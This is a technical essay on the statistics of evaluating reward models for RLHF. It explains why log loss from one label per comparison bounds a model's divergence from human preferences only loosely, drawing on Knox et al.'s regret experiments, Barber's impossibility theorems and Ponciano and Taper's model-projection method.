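Theory doesn't yet provide a way to calculate how close a particular reward model is to human preferences. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that decisions based on a deep reward model approach the best possible ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward varies smoothly with the input. One term in the guarantee shrinks in proportion to N^(−β/(d+2β)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of input dimensions and β measures smoothness. With 4,096 dimensions and β = 1, a million comparisons reduce this factor by only 0.3%. The guarantee also contains unspecified constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate a bound for a particular model.

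### Accuracy and confidence

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the person picked the response with the higher score. It depends only on whether each prediction is above or below 50%. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response in every comparison:

| Predicted probability | Accuracy | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.685 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.611 |
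| 0.99 | 70% | 1.389 |

The second and third models both have 70% accuracy, although the second is perfect and the third has a worse log loss than a coin toss. The highest possible accuracy depends on how much people disagree, which a developer with one label per comparison doesn't know. The developer therefore can't tell from the 70% that the second model is perfect.

Accuracy and log loss can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response in half the comparisons and 55% do in the rest. Model C predicts a 0.99 probability that the first response is preferred in every comparison. Model D predicts 0.90 in the first half and 0.45 in the second, so it picks the less popular response in the close comparisons. C has the higher accuracy, 72.5% against 67.5%, but D has the better (lower) log loss, 0.52 against 1.27.

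Sun and colleagues argue that C's errors may not matter. If developers use a reward model only to pick the better response, it only has to put responses in the right order, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. This is a reasonable argument for using accuracy to measure ordering, but it also makes accuracy a poor guide to whether q(x) is close to p(x). *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking accuracy, calibration and the behaviour that results from using the reward model. Calibration means, for example, that people pick the first response in 80% of the comparisons where the model predicts 0.8.

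### Partial return against regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used held-out log loss to compare two theories of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour. Under the usual theory, people prefer the stretch with the higher partial return, meaning the sum of the rewards collected along the way. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead prefer the stretch with less regret, a measure of how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

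regret = value of the starting position − (partial return + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the most reward that an agent could still collect from there. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and a vehicle starts five steps from its goal, so the starting value is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a partial return of −2 and a final value of −3, so the regret is 0. Two steps away also give a partial return of −2, but the final value is −7, so the regret is 4. The partial return model applies a logistic function to the difference in partial return, which is 0, and predicts that people will split evenly between the two paths. The regret model applies the same function to the difference in regret and predicts that 98% will prefer the path towards the goal.

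The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They lost 1 point per move on ordinary road and 2 on brick, gained 1 for a coin, and lost 1 for a roadblock. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move paths. They could also answer "same", which the researchers counted as half a vote for each path, or "can't tell", which they left out. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for poor answers to a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep. The other 50 supplied 1,812 preferences.

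Both models used the true reward function, which the researchers had written themselves. Only one number had to be fitted for each, a scaling factor that determines how strongly a difference in return or regret affects the predicted probability. The researchers also tested a more flexible model with separate weights for the starting value, the partial return and the final value. Ten-fold cross-validation gave these losses:

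| Model | Fitted numbers | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 1 | 0.620 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.573 |
| Three weights | 3 | 0.548 |

Counting parameters would have been adequate here. The regret model's advantage of 0.047 nats over partial return corresponds to an AIC difference of about 170. The labels weren't fully independent, since each person gave about 36 of them, and the published losses have no standard errors. But another analysis also counts against the partial return model. That model predicts the same preference probability for all pairs with the same difference in partial return, yet people's choices among such pairs still varied with the change in the position's value.

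### How far away the regret model could be

The ranking shows that regret predicted these people's choices in this game better than partial return did. It also gives a lower bound on the regret model's divergence from their preferences. Label entropy can't exceed any model's expected loss, so, apart from sampling error, it is at most 0.548 nats here. The regret model's loss is 0.573 nats, so its divergence is at least 0.025 nats.

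Comparing losses can't put a useful upper limit on a model's distance from human preferences. If people were almost unanimous about every pair, the label entropy would be close to zero and the regret model's divergence close to 0.573. The possible range runs from moderate to far beyond large on the rough scale of Commenges and colleagues. Finding a better model can raise the minimum distance for the others, but it can't show that the better model is close. The 1,812 preferences covered only 1,245 different pairs, so some pairs had more than one label. Those repeated labels contain information about the label entropy, but the comparison of losses doesn't use it.

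The fitted weights suggest that people took the starting position into account about half as much as the regret model assumes. Scaled so that the largest is 1, the weights were −0.53 for the starting value, 1.0 for the partial return and 0.94 for the final value. In the regret model, they are −1, 1 and 1.

### When a perfect log loss isn't enough

Knox and colleagues also proved that if people choose according to regret, and the data include every possible pair infinitely often, minimising log loss recovers a reward function with the same best actions as the true one. They gave three kinds of counterexample to show that partial return has no such guarantee.

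In one example, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky action earns 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But someone who always picks the outcome with more reward would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. Their preference labels would be the same, so no amount of data can distinguish the two reward functions.

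Another counterexample involves tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between paths of equal length. But if the agent originally lost 1 point per step, it now gains 1 and does best by never reaching the goal. Both reward functions have the same log loss, which could be the lowest possible. In the third counterexample, the comparisons cover only single steps, as is usual for language models, so they can't show how much future rewards should count.

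This problem also appeared with the human data. Knox and colleagues fitted reward functions to the preferences and calculated the best policy for each one. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. With the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial return model's scored −12.7. They had collected the remaining preferences specifically to help partial return. These included paths that ended early, which made it possible to tell whether an extra step was good or bad. With the full dataset, both models produced policies that scored above 0.9, although the regret model did so more often when fitted to only small portions of the data.

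Lower log loss didn't always lead to better policies. The model with three weights predicted people's choices best, but the regret model produced near-optimal policies at least as often at every training set size.

### Comparisons since 2022

Later work supports the regret model's advantage over partial return, but only for some tasks and some ways of asking people for their preferences. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) concludes that partial return rarely describes preferences between stretches of behaviour accurately, but also that regret doesn't describe everyone's preferences either.

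Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change how well the partial return and regret models fit people's preferences. They used a similar delivery game and compared each model's log loss on labels from people who had received different instructions. Showing people each path's partial return or regret, or training them to calculate it, lowered the corresponding model's log loss. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" slightly improved the partial return model's fit, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change the regret model's fit.

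These experiments keep the model fixed and change the labels, so the label entropy no longer cancels. If training makes people more consistent, log loss can fall without any reduction in divergence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They point out that if a group had merely come to understand the game better, its labels should have had the lowest loss under both models, which isn't what they found. Greater consistency alone would presumably also have given a group the lowest loss under both models. But we can't tell from the experiments how much of each fall in log loss came from a smaller divergence.

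Log loss and policy quality also diverged elsewhere in the experiments. Training people to judge by partial return helped the partial return model predict their labels, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the model's failure to identify the right reward function.

None of this shows which model best describes choices between chatbot responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between partial return and regret. The main assumption left to test is the Bradley-Terry rule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that existing proofs that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores assume the data follow this rule. The paper examines what reward a model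 learns from a given dataset.

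## What one label per comparison can and cannot say about the remaining distance

Held-out log loss bounds a reward model's divergence from people's choices both above and below, even when each comparison has only one label. Because a person picks either the first response or the second, the labels are discrete and their entropy can't be negative, so the divergence can't exceed the expected log loss. A model with a log loss of 0.57 is therefore between 0 and 0.57 nats from the process that generated the labels. The divergence is 0.57 only if the entropy is zero, which would mean that everyone agrees on every comparison. Gruber and colleagues note that any real randomness in discrete outcomes makes the entropy positive.

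### A certificate from log loss alone

This bound is enough for a certificate, though a weak one. Suppose a model's predictions always stay between 0.05 and 0.95, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The log loss on each label is then between 0.051 and 2.996 nats. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that with 10,000 held-out labels, the measured log loss has at most a 5% chance of being more than 0.036 nats below the expected log loss. A developer who measures 0.57 can therefore certify, with 95% confidence, that the divergence is at most 0.606. The only other assumption is that the labels are independent and come from the process the certificate describes. But a model that always predicts 50% is at most 0.693 nats away, so the certified limit is only slightly better than the limit for that model.

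The Brier score gives a similar bound on the squared gap. It is the average of (q(x) − label)², where the label is 1 if the person picked the first response and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the squared gap plus the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)). *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have perfect probabilities or poor ones, depending on how much of the score is noise.

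A developer who wants to certify a squared gap of at most 0.01 this way needs a Brier score of at most 0.01. If every comparison were equally divisive, even a perfect model would reach that score only if about 99% of people agreed on each one. The question about the South African president, where p might be 0.98, would be too divisive.

When ecologists model continuous measurements, the log loss is not an upper bound on the divergence, because the entropy can be negative. Suppose the lengths of some animal are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 metres, and a model spreads them evenly between 0 and 0.2. The true density is 10 per metre and the model's is 5, so the entropy is −ln 10, or −2.303, and the log loss is −ln 5, or −1.609. The divergence is 0.693, which is larger than the log loss. Switching to centimetres would add 4.605 to both the entropy and the log loss without changing the divergence.

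### A better rival gives a lower bound

Another model's log loss was 0.025 nats lower than that of Knox and colleagues' regret model, so the regret model was at least 0.025 nats from people's choices, apart from sampling error. A developer can allow for sampling error by using the standard error of the difference. If one model's log loss is 0.57 nats, another's is 0.55 and the standard error of the difference is 0.003, the developer can be 95% confident that the first model is at least 0.015 nats from people's choices.

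A developer could create a rival without training a new network, by multiplying all of the model's score differences by one fitted number. If this lowers the held-out log loss by 0.03 nats, the original model was at least that far from human preferences.

Ranking the reward model against better competing models doesn't lower the upper bound of 0.57 on the remaining distance. A better analysis of the same labels can't lower it either, unless the developer assumes something about p(x).

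### The divided world and the unanimous world

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, all different, with one label each. The reward model predicts 0.5 for every comparison. Two very different worlds could have produced these labels:

- In the divided world, every comparison splits people evenly, so each label is like a fresh coin toss.
- In the unanimous world, everyone agrees on every comparison. They favour the first response in half of them, following a pattern that no learner can find. It is as if someone had tossed a coin once for each comparison and everyone had then followed the result.

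In either world, the developer sees about 5,000 labels for the first response and no relation between the labels and the text. Each possible set of labels has the same probability in both worlds, so no statistic can favour one world over the other. The model's log loss is 0.693 nats in both, although the model matches human preferences exactly in the divided world and is 0.693 nats away from them in the unanimous one.

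Less extreme worlds would produce the same data too, if the pattern is equally hard to find:

| True choice probabilities | Label entropy | Divergence of the 50% model | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.3, half 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.04 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 |

Suppose a procedure gives upper bounds on the divergence that are correct at least 95% of the time in every possible world. In the unanimous world, any bound below 0.693 is false, so the procedure can give such a bound at most 5% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in the divided world, so the procedure can give such a bound at most 5% of the time there too, even though the model is perfect. Even a million comparisons wouldn't help, as long as none of them repeats.

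The argument also works for other models and other choice probabilities. For any generating process, there is an alternative in which everyone would make the same choice on each comparison. With one label per comparison, both processes give data with the same distribution. But in the alternative the label entropy is zero, so the model's divergence equals its log loss. A bound that is valid in both cases must be at least as large as the log loss, so log loss is the best upper bound available without further assumptions, apart from sampling error.

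The unanimous world matters even though people presumably agree for a reason that a good enough learner could find, because the pattern only has to be too hard for the methods the developer actually uses. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes this idea precise. A test receives a case together with either its real outcome or one simulated from the model's predictions. The model passes if no test in a chosen class can tell the two apart by more than a small margin. If the class contains every efficient computation, no efficient test of observed outcomes can refute the model, although its probabilities may still be wrong.

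On coding prompts, expert labellers who run two long programs might almost all agree on which one works, even if a small reward model finds no pattern in their choices. A larger model might find the pattern, and comparing the two models would then show how far the small one was from the experts' preferences. Until someone trains that larger model, a single label per comparison is consistent with both agreement and disagreement among the experts.

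### Barber's theorems

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) turns this kind of argument into general theorems. It considers methods that take n independent labelled examples and return an interval for p(x) on a new one. A 90% interval must contain p(x) with probability at least 0.9, whatever the distribution of examples and labels. This requirement is fairly lenient because the 90% is an average over new examples. A method could miss p(x) on every question about poetry and still meet it, if such questions are rare enough.

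Barber proves that such an interval must also contain the new label itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The theorem applies whenever no single example has a positive probability of being drawn. If people split evenly on every comparison, the interval must contain both 0 and 1 at least 80% of the time, so it usually covers the whole range.

The proof builds a unanimous world from a long list:

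1. Draw a trillion comparisons from the true distribution.
2. Give each one a single fixed label, drawn according to its p(x).
3. Let a developer sample 10,000 labelled comparisons from the list.

The chance that the developer draws any comparison twice is at most about one in 10,000, and a longer list would make it arbitrarily small. If there are no repeats, the sample has the same distribution as one from the original process. But in the list, each comparison's choice probability is its fixed label, so an interval that is valid for the list must contain that label.

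Barber also derives a minimum expected length for the intervals. If the same share t of people prefer the less popular response on every comparison, the minimum for a 90% interval is 1 − 0.1/(2t) when t is above 0.1, and t/0.2 otherwise.

| Share who prefer the more popular response | Minimum expected length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

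The formula for the minimum expected length doesn't include the sample size. When people split evenly, no valid method has a shorter expected length than one that ignores the data and returns the full range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. Barber also constructs a valid method whose expected length approaches the minimum in large samples, provided that some algorithm can learn p(x).

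These theorems concern intervals for individual comparisons, whereas a certificate for a reward model would usually bound an average. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove a similar result for the average absolute difference between p(x) and an estimate of it. Suppose a method's upper bound on this average holds with probability at least 0.95 for every distribution. If the distribution of comparisons has no point masses, the bound must be at least the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) with probability at least 0.95. That average is 0.21 when every comparison splits people 70 to 30, so even a perfect reward model couldn't reliably be certified as within 20 percentage points on average.

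### Text is discrete but rarely repeats

Text doesn't quite meet the condition about point masses, because there are only finitely many responses of a given length, so each possible comparison could have a small positive probability. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) shows that the effect on interval length depends on how many distinct values it takes to cover most of the probability. For a reward model, this would be the number of distinct comparisons needed, M. If M is much larger than n², valid intervals can't shrink towards zero length. If M is much smaller, they can, and the shortest possible length is roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

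The threshold is n² because n comparisons form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/M chance of being a match if all M possible comparisons are equally likely. With 10,000 labels, a developer should expect about 50 matches if there are a million possible comparisons, and 0.00005 if there are a trillion.

M is very large for ordinary text. If every response to a prompt has exactly 20 words, with two equally likely options for each word, there are about a million possible responses and 550 billion pairs of them. A developer would need about 740,000 labels for that one prompt before n² reached M. Real responses are often hundreds of words long, which makes M far larger.

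The two-worlds argument also works directly for text, since it fails only if a comparison repeats. If people split evenly, the minimum length of 0.9 falls by at most the chance of a repeat. For 10,000 comparisons from the 20-word prompt, this chance is about one in 10,000. So for practical purposes, Barber's result applies to most preference datasets, even though they don't meet its condition.

Some comparisons get more than one label. If a company used only 1,000 fixed comparisons, 10,000 labels would give about ten for each. Short paths in a small grid world also repeat, as they did in Knox and colleagues' data.

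Lee and Barber's result implies that intervals can shrink even when M is larger than n, so that most new comparisons have never had a label. The few that repeat by chance serve as a random check on the model. Knowing the distribution of comparisons exactly doesn't improve the lower bound, so generating more unlabelled responses wouldn't improve it either. But a developer can create repeats deliberately by asking two people about each comparison, and Johnson and colleagues show that the impossibility result then no longer applies.

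### Assuming that similar comparisons get similar choices

Similar comparisons could replace repeated ones if p(x) changes slowly from one to the next. Suppose a developer represents each of n comparisons as a point with d coordinates and knows a limit on how quickly p(x) can change with distance. Averaging the labels of nearby points then estimates p(x) with an error roughly proportional to n^(−1/(2+d)). For a million comparisons, this factor is 0.01 with one coordinate and 0.32 with ten. Language models use thousands of coordinates, which would put the factor close to 1, but Barber notes that if the points lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the error may depend on that smaller number instead.

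The developer also has to know how smooth p(x) is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe the case of one coordinate, where s measures smoothness and a confidence band can have a width of about n^(−s/(2s+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 observations and s = 2, the width is about 0.025. If the developer is unsure of s and wants a band that is valid for any s down to 0.1, the width rises to about 0.46, even if the true function has s = 2, because the band must also cover rougher functions.

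I would not expect smoothness to hold for the raw text of responses.

Changing one name in an answer about the South African president, or one digit in the answer to an arithmetic problem, can move p(x) from near 1 to near 0. A good representation would place the original and changed answers far apart. But much of what the developer wanted to find out is whether a model's representation does this for every distinction people care about.

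### Trusting a class of models

A developer could instead assume that score differences are a linear function of d known features and that the Bradley-Terry rule holds exactly. The error of a fitted logistic regression is then roughly proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.64 for 10,000 comparisons and 0.064 for a million.

Estimating how noisy the labels are can take far less data than learning the model. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) shows this first for numerical outcomes that equal a linear function of the features plus independent noise. In the simplest case, the d features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. A rough estimate of the noise level then takes a number of examples proportional to √d, which is 64 for 4,096 features, while learning the function takes a number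 proportional to d.

This works because pairs of examples contain information about the noise. For each pair of different examples, we multiply the two outcomes together and then by the dot product of the two feature vectors. The average over many pairs equals the variance that the linear function explains, and it is high when examples with similar features tend to have similar outcomes. If the linear model is correct, the remaining variance is noise.

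Kong and Valiant need stronger assumptions to estimate the error rate of the best linear classifier from binary labels. The features must follow a normal distribution, the labels must follow a logistic model, and both labels must be equally common. Under these assumptions, the variance of the true score differences determines both that error rate and the label entropy. A developer could therefore use the estimated error rate to calculate the entropy, then subtract the entropy from a reward model's log loss to estimate the divergence.

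The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the assumptions behind it. For numerical outcomes, Kong and Valiant's simplest estimator still works when the true function isn't linear, but it measures everything the best linear function leaves unexplained, including noise and any non-linear pattern. A linear function explains nothing in either the divided or the unanimous world, so the estimator would produce the same estimate for both.

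Even when a linear model is correct, nobody can reliably distinguish noiseless labels from pure noise with fewer examples than some fixed fraction of the number of features, without limits on the features' correlations or the size of their effects. A developer who fits billions of parameters to 10,000 comparisons is presumably in a similar position.

Common measures of a model's uncertainty also depend on assumptions that may be false. One such measure is the disagreement among an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. Johnson and colleagues tested an ensemble and a Gaussian process, which assumes a particular kind of smoothness, on a probability curve that varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. With a large sample, both methods gave low uncertainty where the curve varied rapidly, even though their predictions there were wrong. In the unanimous world, the members of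 an ensemble could all predict 0.5, with almost no disagreement.

### Calibration without closeness

One label per comparison is enough to estimate averages over large groups of comparisons. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 independent labels on comparisons for which the model predicts about 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of labels that favor the first response is within 4.3 percentage points of the group's average p(x) with probability at least 0.95. This bound does not require p(x) to be smooth. If such averages match the predictions at every level, the model is calibrated.

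But a calibrated model can still be far from p(x) on every comparison in a group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The classifier would then be perfectly calibrated for the group but wrong by 40 percentage points for every person in it, and its average divergence from the true probabilities would be 0.42 nats.

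Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decomposition that separates the two kinds of error:

expected log loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + label entropy

Calibration loss comes from the difference between each prediction and the average p(x) among the comparisons that receive that prediction. Grouping loss comes from the variation of p(x) around that average. The two losses add up to the divergence. In the unanimous world, the 50% model has no calibration loss and a grouping loss of 0.693.

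High accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss either. Suppose a reward model predicts 0.75 for a group of comparisons, while the true probability is 0.51 in half of them and 0.99 in the other half. The model is calibrated and always picks the more popular response, so no model could be more accurate. Yet it is off by 24 percentage points on every comparison, and its average divergence from the true probabilities is 0.19 nats.

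Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss by dividing comparisons with the same prediction into regions. For example, a developer could take the comparisons where a reward model predicts 0.7 and separate coding prompts from the rest. If this gives two equal groups, and people pick the first response 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, the grouping loss at that prediction is at least 0.024 nats. This is the same as comparing the model with a rival that predicts 0.6 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The researchers found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, particularly on data unlike the training data.

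Smaller regions can reveal more of the grouping loss, but each contains fewer labels, so chance differences between regions inflate the estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this bias. If a developer kept dividing until each region held a single comparison, every share would be 0 or 1, and the uncorrected estimate would be as large as if people were unanimous on every comparison.

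## Estimating the distance from the relations among the candidates

A developer with several reward models can measure the distances between them from their predictions alone. Ponciano and Taper argue that analysts, who normally ignore these distances in model selection, can use them to estimate how far the best model is from the generating process. They call their method "model projections in model space."

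### Placing the models on a map

The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the divergence between each pair of fitted models in both directions, and average the two.
2. Treat this average as a squared distance, as Akaike did, and take its square root.
3. Place the models on a flat map, usually with two dimensions, so that models with a small divergence are close together.
4. Find the point m on the map directly beneath the generating process, and the height h of the generating process above it.

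The third step uses non-metric multidimensional scaling, an algorithm that moves points around until the order of the distances on the map matches the order in the table as well as possible. The fourth step uses Pythagoras' theorem. For every model,

log loss − label entropy = (distance on the map from the model to m)² + h²

The left side is the model's divergence. The height is the same for every model, so a computer can search for the position of m that makes the values of h² as close to equal as possible.

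Suppose three reward models are at (0, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3) on the map, with log losses of 0.54, 0.62 and 0.57 nats. If m is at (a, b), the second model's squared distance from m exceeds the first's by 0.16 − 0.8a, which must equal the difference in their log losses, 0.08, so a is 0.1. For the third model, 0.09 − 0.6b = 0.03, so b is also 0.1.

### Why the map needs a separate entropy estimate

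The first model's squared distance from m is 0.02. Subtracting this from its log loss leaves 0.52 nats, which is the sum of the label entropy and h². The map can't divide that sum between them:

| Label entropy | h² | First model's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

A fourth model would add another equation containing the same sum. In Akaike's notation, Sgg and h² appear only as a difference. Ponciano and Taper acknowledge this and say they had missed it in an earlier version of the method.

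If the geometry is accurate, the map shows that the first model is at least 0.02 nats from people's choices, even though neither of the others has a lower log loss. But it could still be as far away as 0.54 nats, its own log loss. To find out where in that range it lies, the developer needs a separate estimate of the label entropy. Subtracting that estimate from each model's log loss would give the distance without the map. The map would still be useful for designing a better model, since the models nearest to m may have features worth combining.

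### Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

Ponciano and Taper recommend an entropy estimator from *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (Berrett, Samworth and Yuan, 2016). Entropy is the average of minus the log of the probability density, and observations are closer together where the density is higher. Suppose that, of 1,000 other observations on a line, the fifth nearest to a given observation is 0.005 away. Then about 5 in 1,000 observations lie in an interval 0.01 wide, so the density there is about 0.5 and minus its log is about 0.69. Averaging this over all observations gives a rough estimate of the entropy.

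With d measurements per observation, the interval becomes a ball, and the full formula is

entropy estimate = average of ln[(n − 1) × V × ρ^d / e^ψ(k)]

Here ρ is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The term e^ψ(k) is a slightly corrected version of k, about 4.5 when k is 5.

The calculation treats the density as constant within each ball. With many measurements, even the nearest neighbours are far away, so the balls are large and the estimate is biased. Berrett and colleagues show that the original estimator typically reaches the best possible large-sample accuracy only in three dimensions or fewer. Their version combines the estimates for several values of k, with weights that cancel the main biases. It works in any number of dimensions if the observations are independent and the density is smooth enough (roughly, if it has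 more than d/2 derivatives). Ponciano and Taper report that their implementation performed well in simulations with up to 15 dimensions.

Berrett and colleagues also provide a confidence interval for the entropy. In large samples, the standard error is the standard deviation of the log density divided by √n. If each observation consists of seven jointly normal measurements, that standard deviation is 1.87, so 150 observations give a standard error of about 0.15 nats. Reducing it to 0.004 nats would take about 219,000 observations.

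### The shrubland test

One of Ponciano and Taper's two tests used simulated data on how plant diversity recovers after fires in California. They based the simulation on a published model of 90 sites that researchers had followed for five years. The model links seven variables; for example, the age of the vegetation affects how intensely it burns, which affects plant cover, which affects the number of species. Ponciano and Taper fitted 41 models to the simulated data, some too simple and some too complicated, and left out the model that had generated the data.

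The estimate of Sgg was −9.881, and the true value was −9.877. An error of 0.004 nats would be small enough for many purposes. But this is only one estimate, and unless the simulated dataset was very large, it was partly luck that it came so close.

The estimated position of m was somewhat closer to the true one than the Akaike-weighted average of the models was, and it depended less on which models were included. Removing up to 30 models one at a time from the left side of the map made the weighted average drift to the right, while the estimate of m stayed near its original position. Removing models from the right moved the estimate more. Unlike a weighted average, m can lie outside the range of the candidates.

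The estimated height, h, is harder to interpret. Ponciano and Taper (2018), in *Multi-model inference through projections in model space*, put it at 0.00018, against a true value of 0.000000058. An error of 0.004 in the entropy estimate, Sgg, changes h² by 0.004, the square of about 0.06, so the entropy estimate is far too imprecise to support a height of 0.00018.

### The horseshoe crab test

The other test used counts of horseshoe crabs. Females come ashore at high tide to spawn, usually paired with a male. Other males, called satellites, sometimes gather around the pair. Ponciano and Taper used an existing simulation of this behaviour, so they could calculate the true probabilities. They simulated 300 tides and sorted the pairs on each tide by whether they had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, or at least 5 satellites. The first tide had 395 pairs, with 112, 96, 101, 48, 22 and 16 in the six categories.

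They then fitted nine standard models of counts. The simplest was the Poisson distribution, which has one parameter. More flexible ones included the negative binomial, which allows more variation, and "zero-inflated" versions, which allow extra pairs with no satellites. A "hurdle" model treats whether a pair has any satellites separately from how many it has.

For this test, they seem to have estimated Sgg from the proportion of pairs in each category instead of from nearest neighbours. This amounts to fitting a saturated model, which gives every category its own probability. The estimate was −15.96 per tide and the true value was −16.01.

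On a map about 5.2 across, the estimated position of m was 0.38 from the true position, while the weighted average of the models was 1.78 from it. But the hurdle model had an Akaike weight of almost exactly 1, so the weighted average was just that model's position, and the test compared m with a single model.

### Three different winners

Ponciano and Taper published enough numbers to compare three ways of ranking the models. Their cross-entropies are totals for 300 tides, but Sgg is for one tide, so the divergences below were calculated by dividing the totals by 300 before subtracting.

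| Model | AIC above the lowest | True divergence, nats per tide | Estimated map distance from the generating process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle negative binomial | 0 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| Zero-inflated negative binomial | 43 | 2.10 | 1.67 |
| Negative binomial–Poisson mixture | 148 | 2.20 | 1.67 |
| Poisson–negative binomial mixture | 288 | 2.16 | 1.97 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 447 | 2.27 | 1.27 |
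| Negative binomial | 943 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

AIC ranks the hurdle model first, but the zero-inflated negative binomial is closest by true divergence. The zero-inflated Poisson is nearest on the map but only fifth by true divergence. The other three models are much further away on all three measures.

AIC's error is fairly minor, because the five best models are within 0.18 nats of one another. The map's error is more serious, because it remained when Ponciano and Taper redrew the map with the true cross-entropies. The zero-inflated Poisson was still the nearest, at 1.35, compared with 1.71 for the zero-inflated negative binomial. Simulating more tides therefore wouldn't fix the order.

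The scaling algorithm is a likely cause, because it preserves the order of the distances but not their sizes. The average divergence between the Poisson and the negative binomial is about 12 times the one between the two zero-inflated models, but the squared distance between the first pair on the map is 109 times that between the second. Pythagoras' theorem requires squared distances that match the divergences in nats, and these don't. With the true values, the equation gives an h² of 0.46 for the zero-inflated Poisson and −0.83 for the zero-inflated negative binomial, although the two should be equal and a square can't be negative.

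Ponciano and Taper report an estimated height of 0.00032 and a true height of 0.00037. Both heights come from the same map, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. An analyst could avoid this problem with a scaling method that preserves the distances themselves, or by not flattening the models onto a map. Ponciano and Taper say that reducing the number of dimensions is essential only for drawing the picture.

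Subtracting the entropy directly also gives a poor answer here. The hurdle model's estimated divergence is 1.30 nats per tide, 40% below the true value of 2.18. The error in Sgg is only 0.05, and nearly all the rest comes from the cross-entropy, which Ponciano and Taper calculated from the same counts they had used to fit the model. Reusing the counts, which held-out labels would avoid, probably explains part of the error.

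Ponciano and Taper calculated that the true height was also nearly zero in both tests, so neither test shows whether the method would detect a generating process far above the map, which is the case a developer would most want to know about.

### Stated limits and later work

Ponciano and Taper state several limits of their method. The nearest-neighbour estimator requires independent observations. The geometry works best for models close to the generating process, because Akaike treated an angle as a right angle when it is only approximately one. For models far from that process, AIC becomes a biased and erratic estimate of cross-entropy, and a very bad model can sometimes rank first. They suggest replacing AIC with Takeuchi's criterion or one based on resampling. They hadn't yet worked out confidence bounds for the map, so the method estimates the distance but doesn't guarantee how accurate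 the estimate is.

Taper, Lele and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Global and Local Uncertainty of Scientific Evidence*, addressed part of this last problem. They draw many new samples from the original data with replacement, refit two models to each, and recalculate the difference between the models' scores. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval that doesn't require either model to be correct. But the interval covers only the difference between the two models' divergences, in which the entropy of the generating process cancels, so it measures how secure their ranking is. The same resampling would distort a nearest-neighbour entropy estimate, because the new samples contain exact duplicates, which are at a distance of zero from each other.

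A few months later, Taper, Ponciano and Toquenaga (2022), in *Evidential Statistics, Model Identification, and Science*, wrote that the map's uncertainty was still not fully worked out. They also described two related projects. Shimodaira and Terada drew a similar map of possible evolutionary trees, but used hypothesis tests instead of an entropy estimate. Toquenaga and Gagné applied the projection method to computer programs that reconstruct a genetic sequence from fragments. They measured distance by the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another, and their map correctly identified the best reconstruction in a test with a known sequence. That result is encouraging for the map, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone can estimate the entropy of human choices.

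### Reward models have an easy half and a hard half

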